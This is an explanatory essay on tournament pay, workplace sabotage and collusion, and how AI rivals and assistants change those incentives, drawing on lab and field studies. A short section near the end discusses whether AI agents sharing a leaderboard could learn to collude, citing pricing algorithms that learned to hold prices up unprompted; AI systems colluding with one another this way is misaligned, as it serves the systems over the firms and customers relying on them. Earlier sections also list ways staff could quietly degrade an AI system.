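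People helped less where promotion was worth more. Among groups with longer-serving members, raising the expected prize from about $30 to $63 a week per person lowered the estimated chance of the most helpful answer from 52% to 42%. The fall was smaller, to 47%, when the researchers let the prize's effect vary with other features of the job, such as how often the group met its supervisor to discuss targets. Frequent meetings weakened the effect, perhaps because supervisors could then see who had helped. Absenteeism was also lower where prizes were larger, so people seem to have worked harder on their own jobs while helping less. In the published version, piece rates and profit-sharing had little effect on helping.

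This is an association from a single survey, and the researchers had to infer the size of the prize from the part of earnings that workers' characteristics did not explain. Experiments give firmer evidence that the prize is the cause. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, a laboratory study by Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch (2011), participants put in more effort and sabotaged more when the gap between the winning and losing wage was larger. They did less damage when the instructions used the word "sabotage", which suggests that guilt helps deter it.

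Sabotage at work often takes the form of an unfair opinion of a coworker's output. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, had 160 students prepare letters and hand-address envelopes for half an hour in groups of eight. Everyone then counted the others' envelopes and rated their quality. In all versions, participants earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. In two versions, the top producer also won $25, and in one of these, coworkers' counts and ratings helped decide pay and the winner. A postal worker with no stake in the result gave an honest assessment of the envelopes.

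| Average per person | No bonus | $25 bonus, supervisor judges | $25 bonus, coworkers judge too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes finished | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted for quality by coworkers | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

When coworkers' opinions counted, they undercounted each other's output by two envelopes, and nine times they reported that a rival had produced nothing. The larger loss came from people working less. People who think their rivals will cheat them out of a prize have less reason to work for it, and only 60% of participants in that version expected an accurate count. Once Carpenter and colleagues controlled for those expectations, the fall in output disappeared.

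In the middle column, coworkers gave low ratings even though they had nothing to gain from them, but that gap could be due to chance. Carpenter and colleagues attribute 47% of the undercounting in the last column to the emotional response to competition and the rest to strategy.

*Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics* (Dugar and Kamei, 2025) found a stronger version of this pattern among professional vegetable packers in West Bengal, India. Workers in groups of three had three minutes to pack tomatoes, and either an expert or the other two members judged their baskets. The prizes totaled 1,400 rupees in every scheme. In the most equal scheme, the winner received 600 and the others 400 each. In the least equal, the winner received 1,000 and the others 200 each.

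Among workers who tried both of these schemes with their peers as judges, the larger gap raised output from 87 to 103 packed tomatoes. But peers undercounted those 103 tomatoes by 4% and marked down their quality by 29%. A harsh quality rating is harder to expose than a false count because it can pass for an honest opinion. Given the choice, 91% of these workers picked the more equal scheme, compared with none of the workers judged only by an expert. The two groups came from different villages and took part in different months, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large contrast.

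People also give rivals lower ratings in ordinary jobs. Huang, Shum and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment*, analyzed five years of ratings at a Chinese professional service firm. Promotion required a rating in the top half of one's rank within the department and objective qualifications such as project experience. When employees met the objective requirements, colleagues of other ranks rated them 0.17 points higher on a ten-point scale, but colleagues of the same rank, who were competing for the same promotions, rated them 0.33 points lower. These lower ratings had little effect on the overall results because most ratings came from people of other ranks.

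### When is an AI worth sabotaging?

In contests with three or more people, the strongest contestant often suffers the most sabotage, because that person is the main obstacle to everyone else. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that someone who expects one rival to beat all the others has no reason to harm anyone but that rival. An AI that ranks first might therefore draw sabotage away from people. But Chowdhury and Gürtler add that sabotage makes no sense once a rival is too far ahead to catch. In the model Liu, Lu and colleagues present in *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, sabotage can be greatest when two rivals are close in productivity.

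Suppose Ana's only rival is an AI with a fixed output, and sabotage costs her as much as it did against a person.

| Ana's rival | Tickets she resolves above the minimum | Tickets she takes from the rival |
|---|---|---|
| An equally able person | 32 | 8 |
| An AI that resolves 45 above the minimum | 44 | 11 |
| An AI that resolves 60 | 45 | 11 |
| An AI that resolves 70 | 21 | 5 |
| An AI that resolves 80 | 5 | 1 |
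| An AI that resolves 100 | 1 | Less than 1 |

Workers sabotage a closely matched AI more than an equally able human, and also work harder against it, because its steady output makes each ticket more likely to decide the result. They almost never sabotage a far stronger AI. A company that sees no sabotage after introducing a powerful AI therefore can't conclude that its staff have accepted it, because they may have given up on the prize.

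The table assumes that Ana is as reluctant to sabotage an AI as she would be to sabotage a person. She may be less reluctant, since nobody loses a bonus and an AI doesn't retaliate next month. That would make a big difference only if she had a realistic chance of catching up with the AI. If her reluctance were halved, she would take more than 20 tickets, instead of 5, from the AI that resolves 70, but only about 3 from the AI that resolves 80.

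Handicapping the AI brings its score within a worker's reach. Deducting 25 tickets from the AI that resolves 70 would restore Ana's effort, as in the model without sabotage, but it would also double the number of tickets she takes from the AI. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a similar effect in a study of British horse races in which better horses carried extra weight to even the odds. The handicaps worked, but they also made jockeys more likely to bump or obstruct other horses.

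Ana also has less sabotage to fear from an AI rival than from a human one. The AI has no reason to mark her down or hide information from her, and the prospect of being cheated doesn't make it work less. If it replaces her human rival, she no longer loses the 8 tickets that the rival used to destroy, but if it joins a leaderboard of ten people, her nine colleagues can still sabotage her.

When agents are paid by comparison with an AI system, they have no reason to harm each other, but they all gain if the system does badly. An agent who lowers the system's ticket count helps the whole team, so colleagues who notice have little reason to report it. Each agent may still hold back and let someone else take the risk.

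### How people could hold an AI back

Ana could sabotage the AI without damaging any software. She could keep solutions to difficult problems in her own notes instead of adding them to the help pages that the AI reads. If the company trains the system on staff replies, she could write careless ones. She could be slow to take over a conversation that the AI needs to hand to a person, so that the conversation counts as a failure for the AI. Or she could report every mistake the AI makes while quietly correcting her colleagues' mistakes.

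Selective reporting is probably the hardest of these to detect because, like a harsh quality rating, it can reflect an honest opinion, and some of the reports will be useful. An employer that ranks people against an AI should be wary of letting those people grade the AI. Delayed handoffs are easier to find because the system records when each one happened.

Some of these acts would also hurt the person responsible. If the AI rival also drafts replies for Ana, a missing help page lowers her count as well as the AI's. If the AI's count falls by ten tickets and Ana's by four, her lead grows by only six. If every agent's count falls by the same amount, her rank among them doesn't change. Staff who use the same system as their AI rival therefore have a reason to keep it working.

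When Ana competes with colleagues who use AI, the simplest form of sabotage is withholding help, which Drago and Garvey studied. A worker who finds a good way to use the tool can keep quiet about it. This takes no effort, disadvantages every rival at once and is almost impossible to punish.

However, workers may withhold knowledge for reasons other than sabotage. They may not have time to write it down, and top performers may hold back because the AI would copy their methods and make their skills less valuable.

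### Bypassing and blaming a robot

The best evidence on how people treat a machine coworker comes from a training factory in Germany. In *Adaptivity and Revealed Robot Aversion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gorny and Schäfer, 2025), people assembled parts for electric motors on a two-station line. The person at the first station could pass each part to the second, where either another person or an industrial robot would finish it, or send it to a waiting queue, which completed it after a delay.

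People passed significantly fewer parts to the robot than to a human coworker, even though teams were equally productive with either. They also held the robot more responsible for the outcome. According to an earlier summary, Gorny and Schäfer's *Adaptive Design in Human-Robot Collaboration*, the decision about blame had financial consequences. In some sessions the robot adjusted its speed to match the first worker's, but this made only a marginal difference to how people treated it.

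These results fit the idea that people feel less obliged to treat a machine well. But bypassing the robot was not sabotage to gain rank, because each finished part earned the team €0.60, whoever completed it, and nobody could get ahead by making the robot look slow. Some participants may have distrusted the robot, and others may have sent parts to a human coworker because it would have felt rude to leave that person with nothing to do.

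The finding about blame is also less certain than the one about passing work. *Prosocial behavior among human workers in robot-augmented production teams* (2023), by Gorny, Renner and Schäfer, used a similar line, with a person at each end and robots in the middle that did the same work whether visible or hidden. When the robots were visible, people assigned relatively more responsibility to themselves and the other person, and less to the robots. They also seemed more generous to each other in a game about dividing money after the shift. This slightly supports the idea that a machine can make people treat one another better, although these participants shared their pay and had no reason to compete.

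People might also sabotage an AI less because it provokes weaker emotions than a human rival. In the experiment with grids, a robot in the line removed the envy that made some people work harder. If the undercounting in the envelope experiment was partly an emotional reaction to human competitors, an AI may not provoke the same reaction. People would then have less desire to harm an AI, even though they would also feel less guilt about doing so. No experiment described here let people harm an AI to win a prize, so we don't know which effect is larger.

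### Sabotage for rank and resistance to job loss

The word "sabotage" had a different meaning in early writing on labor. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a 1912 work that used it to mean deliberately working less efficiently in response to low wages. Workers who did this were resisting their employer, while the workers Lazear describes are trying to beat a colleague. Employees who undermine an AI system could have either motive.

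A worker who fears that the AI will replace her has a reason to make it look bad under any pay scheme, even a fixed salary. That reason grows as the AI improves, because a better system is a greater threat to her job. Sabotage meant to improve her rank should instead fade once the AI is too far ahead to catch. It should also increase with the gap between prizes and be most common among workers close to the cutoff for a bonus, while fear of replacement could affect the whole team.

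A fixed salary doesn't rule out rivalry. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment in which participants received the same pay whatever they did. They still worked harder when they learned their rank, and some paid to damage other people's results when given the chance. A screen that shows people and bots side by side could therefore cause some sabotage even if nobody's bonus depends on the comparison.

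Surveys in which employees admit to undermining their company's AI plans are weak evidence about relative pay unless they also record how those employees are paid and what they did. Sabotage in Lazear's sense lowers a rival's results. Someone who refuses to use an AI tool mainly limits their own output, so the refusal doesn't qualify, though it may frustrate the employer or a vendor that sells such tools and sponsors a survey. Feeding the system bad examples could qualify if the person's rank depends on how well the system does. A survey that counts both as sabotage will make rivalry with AI look more common than it is.

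## Can workers still agree to hold effort down?

A worker who limits her output while her colleagues keep going will probably drop in the ranking. If the whole team slows down by the same amount, the ranking and the prizes stay the same and everyone works less hard. Economists call this collusion, whether the workers discuss it openly or settle into it. Competition from an AI can make such an agreement worthless, but workers who operate the AI may have more to gain from one.

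### Why relative pay invites collusion

Suppose Ana and an equally able colleague, Ben, compete every month for one $2,000 bonus. As in the tournament model, each can resolve 32 tickets more than the minimum, which is as unpleasant as losing $255. To keep the example simple, their only alternative is to hold back and resolve no extra tickets. The table shows each worker's expected bonus, minus $255 if that worker resolves the extra tickets.

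| | Ben works | Ben holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Ana works | $745 each | Ana $1,222, Ben $523 |
| Ana holds back | Ana $523, Ben $1,222 | $1,000 each |

Ana and Ben are each better off working, whatever the other does, yet both would be $255 better off if neither worked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. Fleckinger and colleagues find the same structure in the best relative scheme in their model.

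If the contest happens only once, any promise to hold back is worthless. If it happens every month, Ana and Ben can agree to hold back until one of them breaks the agreement, and to work every month after that. Breaking it gains Ana $222 once and costs her $255 in each later month. If p is the chance that there will be another contest next month, the agreement holds when:

255 × p ÷ (1 − p) ≥ 222

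This requires p to be at least 47%, which most permanent colleagues would easily meet. But the calculation assumes Ana can see whether Ben is working. Luck alone typically moves his count by about 35 tickets, so 32 extra tickets in one month are very weak evidence that he is working.

Sharing the prize avoids that problem. If the workers agree that the winner will give the loser $1,000, each ends up with $1,000 whoever wins, and neither has any reason to work.

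*Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents* (Mookherjee, 1984) works out when a tournament is the employer's best scheme, assuming that each worker takes the others' effort as given. It also discusses problems with that assumption. *Divide and Conquer* (Chen, 2005) credits Mookherjee's paper with pointing out that tournaments are vulnerable to collusion.

Raising the bonus does not always prevent collusion. Suppose the company pays a worker a bonus only for meeting a monthly goal that the other worker misses. If hard work raises each worker's chance of success from 30% to 50%, Fleckinger and colleagues' formulas imply that preventing collusion takes a bonus 2.5 times the usual one. If hard work raises the chance from 40% to 60%, no bonus is large enough, because exactly one worker succeeds just as often when both hold back as when both work hard. The pair therefore collects the same number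 of bonuses on average either way.

An employer could instead try to divide the workers. Ishiguro (2004), in *Collusion and discrimination in organizations*, showed that the best pay scheme that withstands collusion treats equally able workers differently. As Chen explains the result, only the favored worker works, so the employer never gets full effort from both. Chen proposes choosing a favorite by lot, who is more likely to win if both perform well, and telling only one of the two workers who it is. That worker then has a reason to lie when the two negotiate how to share the prize, which makes a deal harder to reach. Few employers seem likely to keep a bonus scheme based on secret favoritism running for long.

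Kvaløy and Olsen (2005) found that when effort is productive enough, the employer's best choice can still be a relative pay scheme designed to withstand collusion.

Larger groups need a higher chance of competing again to sustain an agreement to hold effort down. In *Collusion in Large Contests*, Brookins and Jindapon (2024) model a contest in which a person's chance of winning equals their share of the group's total investment. An agreement among n people to invest nothing can last only if the chance of another round is at least n ÷ (n + 1), which is 67% for two people and 91% for ten.

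In a laboratory experiment, groups of four competed repeatedly for a prize of 120 tokens. People invested about 11 tokens less per round when the chance of another round was 80% than when it was 50%. This is weak evidence of collusion, because even at 80% the estimated average was about 24 tokens, still above the 22.5 that the model predicts without any agreement.

### The fruit farm

Much stronger evidence comes from a UK farm that changed how it paid its fruit pickers halfway through the 2002 season. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) found that the average worker was at least 50% more productive under piece rates than under relative pay.

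*Relative and Absolute Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2004), an earlier draft, follows 142 workers over 108 days. For the first 54 days, the farm adjusted the rate per kilogram so that the average picker in each field earned a fixed hourly wage:

pay = hours × fixed wage × own speed ÷ average speed in the field

Someone who picked 10% faster than average therefore earned 10% more. But if everyone in a field slowed down by a third, the rate per kilogram rose by half and they all earned the same as before. The managers had chosen this scheme because it kept bad weather and poor fields from affecting pay, but they dropped it because they thought people were picking too slowly.

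For the other 54 days, the farm paid a piece rate that it set before picking began and did not revise. It announced the change on the day it took effect, and the tasks, technology and management stayed the same. Picking quality did not decline. Everyone switched at once, so there was no comparison group, but the gain remained after the researchers controlled for other changes over time.

Pure self-interest can't explain such a large gain. One picker's speed hardly affects the average, so in a field of 40 equally able people, the draft's model predicts that selfish workers would pick only about 1% less under relative pay. But if the pickers had acted entirely in the group's interest, they would have picked even less than they did. They behaved as if they gave their own benefit about twice as much weight as the benefit to everyone else.

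Under relative pay, but not under piece rates, people picked more slowly when more of their friends were in the field, especially in small groups. Friends might hold back out of kindness, or because they expect the same in return and would notice if they didn't get it.

The published study helped to separate these explanations by finding that workers held back only when they could monitor one another. They stopped holding back when they picked a second type of fruit, which grew on tall, dense plants that hid them from each other. Workers who held back purely out of kindness would have done so with both fruits. The pickers also lived on the farm and worked together daily, so they had many chances to reward or punish each other.

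The supermarket cashiers discussed earlier sped up when a fast colleague could see them, while the pickers slowed down. *Turning Up the Volume* (Hannan, Towry and Zhang, 2013) suggests why visibility can have either effect. In its first tournament experiment, participants who could observe each other's effort competed harder. In the second, observation reduced effort among people inclined to collude and eventually raised it among those inclined to compete. The cashiers were not ranked against each other, whereas a fast picker lowered everyone else's pay.

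### What an AI rival changes

Suppose the company adds an AI to Ana and Ben's contest, and the AI always resolves 45 tickets more than the minimum. If both people hold back, the AI usually wins and each of them can expect only $193 a month. If both work, each can expect $330. Agreeing to hold back therefore costs each of them $137 a month, whereas before the AI was added it gained each of them $255.

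Machines would have weakened the pickers' agreement in the same way. If half the pickers in a field had been machines working at the usual human speed, and the human pickers had all slowed down by a third, their pay would have fallen by a fifth.

The AI's output can also help a manager detect an agreement to hold effort down. When ten human agents all resolve fewer tickets, a manager can't easily tell whether the month was hard or they agreed to work less. If an AI handles similar tickets and its count doesn't fall, an agreement looks more likely, though the cause could also be a slow screen that only people use.

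The workers also can't punish the AI. Ben keeps his promise because he would lose $255 a month if Ana went back to working hard. An AI with a fixed output gets no bonus and doesn't get tired, so neither her threats nor her disapproval affects it. But people can cooperate with machines. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots that they knew would cooperate until the person defected, and then never again. People cooperated more when the game was likely to last longer. An AI that responds to what people do could therefore take part in an agreement, although few people reached a profitable truce with the bidding systems in Ferraz and Houf's auction.

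Workers may still be able to collude when the AI is far better than they are. If an AI is certain to take one of four bonuses, ten people can still agree to hold back, because each has a 30% chance of getting one of the other three whether they all work hard or all hold back. The AI disrupts collusion most when people could beat it by working hard but will lose to it if they hold back.

If the company uses an AI benchmark instead, the agents don't compete with one another, so Ana's colleagues have no immediate reason to ask her to slow down. They may still have a reason if good results this month raise next month's standard.

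### When workers operate the AI

AI can also increase what workers gain by colluding. Suppose Ana and Ben get a tool that cuts the time per ticket by a fifth. In a 160-hour month, each could resolve the usual 400 tickets and have 32 hours to spare, or use those hours to resolve 100 more. If both resolve 100 more, each gives up the 32 free hours and still has a 50% chance of the bonus.

If Ana and Ben each value free time at $20 an hour, keeping it is worth $640 a month to each. If Ana broke the agreement, she would almost certainly win, which would raise her expected bonus by $954. After subtracting the value of her lost free time, she would gain $314 once, then lose $640 a month when Ben followed her example. The agreement holds if the chance of another contest is at least 33%, compared with 47% without the tool. If their free time is worth only $10 an hour, the required chance rises to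 66%.

A lead of 100 tickets is also much harder to blame on luck than one of 32, so Ben would soon know that Ana had broken her promise. This makes the agreement easier to enforce.

The workers can hide the spare time from their manager by running the tool slowly, spending longer than necessary checking its drafts or using a private account that leaves no record on the company's systems. If the AI rival needs a person to approve its replies, they can also agree to approve them slowly. Slow approval would also be sabotage, and it would remove the fixed competitor that made the workers' agreement to hold effort down unprofitable.

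### Rising targets

Workers can have a reason to hold back even if nobody ranks them. When they expect good results to lead to higher targets, they put in less effort, which is called the ratchet effect. Suppose the company pays Ana $2 for each ticket above her target, and each month's target is her ticket count from the month before. An extra ticket earns her $2 now and costs her $2 next month, so she gains nothing over the two months.

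A shared target based on past output gives workers a reason to collude. If the target for all ten agents is last month's team average, an extra ticket from Ana raises next month's target by a tenth of a ticket and costs each agent 20 cents. She still gains $1.80 overall, but her nine colleagues lose $1.80 between them. Any agent can therefore gain by working faster alone, even though the team as a whole gains nothing. The pickers faced the same problem, except that here the loss comes a month later.

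Something similar may happen in real support centers. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 support agents at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant. Managers warned that targets tend to rise when too many agents meet them. Since the assistant raised average productivity by 15%, it could easily have brought more agents up to their targets. The agents therefore had a reason to hold back, but the managers' warning doesn't show that they did.

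On the fruit farm, the ratchet effect was too weak to stop piece rates from raising output by half. Supervisors set each day's rate according to how fast they expected people to pick, so the pickers had a reason to slow down to keep the rate high.

Doing well early can be risky in a tournament too. *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments* (Ishida, 2006) models a two-stage contest and shows that workers who reveal high ability in the first stage may become targets for sabotage in the second. An agent who finds a much faster way to use AI might therefore keep her count close to everyone else's until the promotion decision is near.

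### Hidden time savings

Workers save time with AI, though official figures suggest the amounts are often modest. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) describes a March 2026 survey in which 55% of US workers said they had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks at work. Among those who had used it in the past week, a quarter said it saved them less than an hour and 31% said it saved them one to two hours.

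Some workers keep the time that AI saves them. *47% of Workers Use AI to Finish Work Early* (Kurtuy, 2026) reports a February survey of 1,000 full-time US employees by a company that sells résumé software. Almost half of those who used AI said they finished early and spent the remaining working hours on personal activities. *Employees Are Secretly Using This Hack to Do Less Work* (Shibu, 2025) cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 57% of employees had used AI at work without disclosing it.

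Concealment may be declining. According to Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026), the share of US workers who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. These surveys asked different questions, and companies with something to sell commissioned some of them, so their percentages are not comparable.

The fruit farm pickers held back together, while a worker who hides AI use may be acting alone. The surveys don't show that colleagues agreed to limit their output, or that workers paid by rank hide AI use more than others do.

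Workers have other reasons for secrecy. *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI* (Caldwell, 2026) describes an April survey of employees who were worried about layoffs. Of these, 62.8% had never told their manager that AI was doing the work, rising to 74.3% at companies that had already laid people off. These results fit a fear that workers who reveal spare time will lose their jobs. This is close to the ratchet effect, but the penalty is harsher.

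Others want to protect their reputation or avoid breaking rules openly. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports an experiment in which people judged a colleague more harshly when the same email summary came with a note that AI had helped. In a 2026 survey by the software company Glean, 36% of the people who gained most from AI hid how much it helped them, often because they were working around an official system that was too slow or limited.

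An employer also can't conclude that workers are hiding gains from AI just because output hasn't risen. The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* reports that, in a survey of 3,200 business leaders by the software company Workday, 85% of employees saved between one and seven hours a week with AI, but nearly 40% of the saved time went on correcting and redoing work. In the survey that Fortune reported, half of the workers said they had spent longer getting AI to do a task than it would have taken them by hand.

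### Can AI agents collude with each other?

If several AI systems share a leaderboard, they might in principle learn to hold back as people do. In simulations, some pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to. Fleckinger and colleagues compare collusion among workers to collusion among rival firms, so the parallel with pricing is reasonable. Direct evidence from contests between AI agents is scarce.

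The pricing results apply here only if the agents gain from holding back. A pricing algorithm that aims for profit earns more when its rivals also charge high prices. An AI that aims to resolve as many tickets as possible gains nothing when another AI slows down. To make the cases alike, the company would have to reward each AI for its rank and charge it for the computing it uses. The systems would also need to compete repeatedly, observe each other's results and adjust to them.

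People can produce the same outcome even if the AI learns nothing. If Ana and Ben agree to set their AI agents to stop at 20 tickets a day, the agents' counts will match every month.

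## Who gains and who stops trying when colleagues use AI?

An AI tool can change how a team's members rank even if everyone works as hard as before, because it helps some people more than others. In customer support, the weakest agents have gained the most and the best have gained almost nothing. When pay depends on rank, this can make the contest closer, which gives people a reason to try harder but also reduces the reward for being good at the job.

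### Newcomers catch up

The most detailed evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of the software company where managers warned that targets tend to rise. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. The company introduced its AI assistant gradually, mainly between fall 2020 and early 2021, and 1,636 of the 5,172 agents received it. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and agents could use, edit or ignore them. Because agents on the same team and in the same office got access at different times, the researchers could compare those who had the assistant with similar agents who didn't have it yet.

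Access to the AI assistant raised the number of problems an agent resolved by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3 an hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%, and the lowest-ranked fifth by 36%. The top fifth resolved no more problems than before, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. New agents who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

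The assistant's training helps explain this pattern. The vendor gave extra weight to conversations by top performers, so the suggestions passed their methods on to other agents, while top performers mostly saw their own habits recommended back to them. The messages of strong and weak agents also became more alike. Some of the improvement seems to have come from learning. When the assistant went down, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely.

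The study doesn't test relative pay. Agents earned bonuses by hitting targets, such as a number of chats per hour, so a top agent lost nothing when a colleague improved, at least until the targets rose. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay, but the researchers had no data on individual pay and could not check how anyone's bonus changed.

If the company had awarded prizes by rank, an agent's rank, and therefore some of the prizes, would have depended partly on the date of a three-hour training session for several months. On the average team, the share of agents with the assistant rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021, and managers sent teammates to different training sessions to avoid disrupting service.

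The assistant was built on GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models, but a later experiment found a similar pattern. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 agents at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, which randomly gave about half of them an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. On average, the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a customer's problem by 7.9% and slightly raised customer ratings, but it did not change how often customers came back with the same problem.

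Again, the agents with the lowest earlier ratings gained most. Those in the top fifth saw their ratings fall with the assistant, and more of their customers got in touch again. All the agents, including the best, had been in the job for less than a year.

AI can also narrow performance gaps outside customer support. In an online experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 1,174 adults solved a business problem, some with an AI assistant and some without. The assistant cut the performance gap between people with more and less education by about three-quarters, from 0.55 to 0.14 standard deviations. Part of the remaining gap arose because the more educated participants used the assistant somewhat more effectively.

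### A closer contest and a smaller reward

Suppose a star agent on Ana's team resolves 450 tickets a month, and a weak colleague who works equally hard resolves 300. They compete for one $2,000 bonus, with the same luck and cost of effort as in the tournament model. An AI assistant then raises the weak agent's output by 36%, to 408, and doesn't change the star's. The star's lead shrinks from 150 tickets to 42.

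The next table shows what the model predicts. The last two columns give each agent's expected bonus minus the burden of their extra effort.

| Star's lead if both work equally hard | Extra tickets each resolves | Star's chance of winning | Star's expected gain | Colleague's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 tickets | Less than 1 | 99.9% | $1,997 | $3 |
| 42 tickets | 22 | 80% | $1,473 | $275 |
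| None | 32 | 50% | $745 | $745 |
| Colleague leads by 42 | 22 | 20% | $275 | $1,473 |

Without the AI assistant, the star is almost certain to win the bonus, so neither agent makes an extra effort. With it, the company gets more work from both the colleague and the star, who now has to defend the bonus.

The star is worse off, though. She works harder and expects to gain $524 less each month. If the assistant closes the gap completely, she works harder still and loses another $728. Her 150-ticket lead used to be worth $1,252 a month to her, which would have been a good reason to study the company's products in her own time. That reason disappears if the assistant gives everyone the same knowledge. Workers in Lazear and Rosen's original model make this kind of decision when they choose how much skill to acquire over a career.

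Workers can therefore put in more effort this month but build less skill over their careers. An employer who measured only the first few months might see everyone trying harder and miss that nobody was trying to become a star any more. A piece rate avoids this problem because a star's pay doesn't depend on how far ahead of her colleagues she is.

The last row of the table differs because the assistant puts the colleague well ahead. This makes the contest one-sided again, so both agents put in less effort.

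### When a star's methods spread

*Backfiring AI?* (2026), by Di Yuan, Manmohan Aseri and Narayan Ramasubbu, presents a mathematical model of employees who compete with one another. The employees have "hard" skills, which an AI can copy by tracking how they work, and "soft" skills, which it can't. The AI learns from the high performers and shares their knowledge with everyone. This directly helps their colleagues, but the high performers may work less because they lose their advantage. The drop in effort can be large enough to lower the whole company's output.

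In *Unintended consequences*, Schmitt (2026) gives Yuan's example of a technology company that pays software engineers for productivity. Some are excellent programmers, while others are weaker at programming but good at communication and critical thinking. When the company trains a coding tool on the best programmers' work, the second group catches up in programming and keeps its other strengths. It then overtakes the first group in rank and pay.

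The tournament model is much simpler than theirs, but it can illustrate how this might happen. Suppose a star's better technical methods are worth 60 extra tickets a month, and a colleague's better way with customers is worth the same amount. They are therefore evenly matched, and they compete for a large bonus of $5,000. An AI then gives the colleague some or all of the star's methods.

| Tickets the AI adds for the colleague | Extra tickets from each worker's effort | Change in the pair's total output |
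|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | – |
| 20 | 74 | +8 |
| 60 | 39 | −22 |

The full-strength AI adds 60 tickets, but the company loses 82 because both workers put in less effort once the colleague is far ahead. An AI that passes on only a third of the star's advantage keeps the contest close and raises total output.

The result depends heavily on the size of the prize. With a bonus of $2,000, the workers make much less extra effort to begin with, so the full-strength AI reduces effort by only 33 tickets' worth and total output rises by 27 tickets. An AI that spreads a star's methods is therefore most likely to reduce total output where competition was producing a lot of effort. In Yuan and colleagues' model, the result also depends on how much employees differ, how much the work relies on hard skills and how effective the AI is.

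The damage can grow over time. In Maryland Smith's *AI Adoption Can Backfire* (2026), Aseri warns that if the people who train the AI stop doing a good job, its recommendations get worse and everyone who relies on them suffers. Ana, in the sabotage example, kept solutions out of the help pages on purpose, but the star can do harm here without intending to, because the AI learns only from ordinary work.

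Aseri argues that any guarantee of the star's pay weakens competition. If the company in the tournament example promises the star at least $4,000, win or lose, winning adds only $1,000, and the star's extra effort falls from 39 tickets to 5. The colleague's falls from 39 to 23 because the star is competing less hard. The guarantee makes the star better off but worsens the problem the company wanted it to solve.

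Yuan and colleagues find that raising the wages of the employees who lose out may not solve the problem either. Yuan told Schmitt that the most effective solution was a cheaper, less powerful AI that helps weaker employees without making them better than the star employee. Aseri also suggests letting only the people who trained the AI benefit from it, at least at first.

Choosing a weaker tool is harder in practice than in a model. A company may lose customers to competitors that use the stronger one, and its own staff may use a better tool privately. Whether a weaker tool helps also depends on how close the employees' performance was to begin with. In the earlier example, where the star led by 150 tickets, a stronger AI would make the contest closer and raise effort until the colleague caught up. Before limiting an AI to keep its stars trying, a company would need to know how much of their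 lead the tool removes.

### Have top performers stopped trying?

Top agents' quality fell at both the software company and Alibaba, but probably not because of the discouragement that this model predicts. At the software company, agents worked towards targets, so a colleague's improvement didn't cost them a bonus. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the AI's suggestions may have distracted top agents or tempted them to send an adequate reply rather than write a better one. Over time, top agents' use of the suggestions rose as quickly as everyone else's, even though they gained much less.

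At Alibaba, agents handled several chats at once. When top agents used the AI assistant, they spent longer away from each customer and replied more slowly in the later part of the chat. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a way of working that had served these agents well.

The design of the Alibaba experiment also counts against discouragement as the explanation. Top agents with and without the assistant faced the same improved colleagues, and those without it had at least as much reason to slow down, since they had no help of their own. If discouragement had caused the fall in quality, the two groups would have differed little, or the group with the assistant might even have done better. The fall must therefore come mostly from having the assistant.

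For the same reason, neither study could easily detect a loss of effort that spread across a whole team. To find one, researchers would need to compare top performers on teams with and without AI under the same relative pay scheme.

There is some indirect evidence that top agents were not badly demoralized. At the software company, agents at every skill level were less likely to quit if they had the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat this finding with caution because managers may have given access to the people they expected to stay. They also found no sign that the assistant was getting worse. Agents who received a later version, trained on more recent chats, improved as much in their first month as those who received an earlier one. But the study covered a short period, and top agents there had no rank to lose.

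### When AI widens the gap

AI doesn't always help the weakest performers most. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a five-month field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. The researchers randomly gave some owners a business assistant on WhatsApp, built on GPT-4, and gave the others a standard business guide.

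The assistant had no clear average effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%, according to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they seem to have chosen different advice to follow.

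That may explain why the results differ from those in customer support. A support agent can often send a suggested reply unchanged, so the skill is already in the suggestion. A business owner has to decide whether cutting prices or buying advertising would help a particular shop, and the AI can't easily supply that judgment. If so, AI should narrow performance gaps where workers can simply follow its suggestions and widen them where workers have to choose among them.

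AI can also create performance gaps between people who used to be equal. McCombs School of Business' *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI* describes a field study of 523 early-career professionals who worked with AI agents. People with nearly identical knowledge and skill could produce very different results, depending on how well they directed the AI and judged its work.

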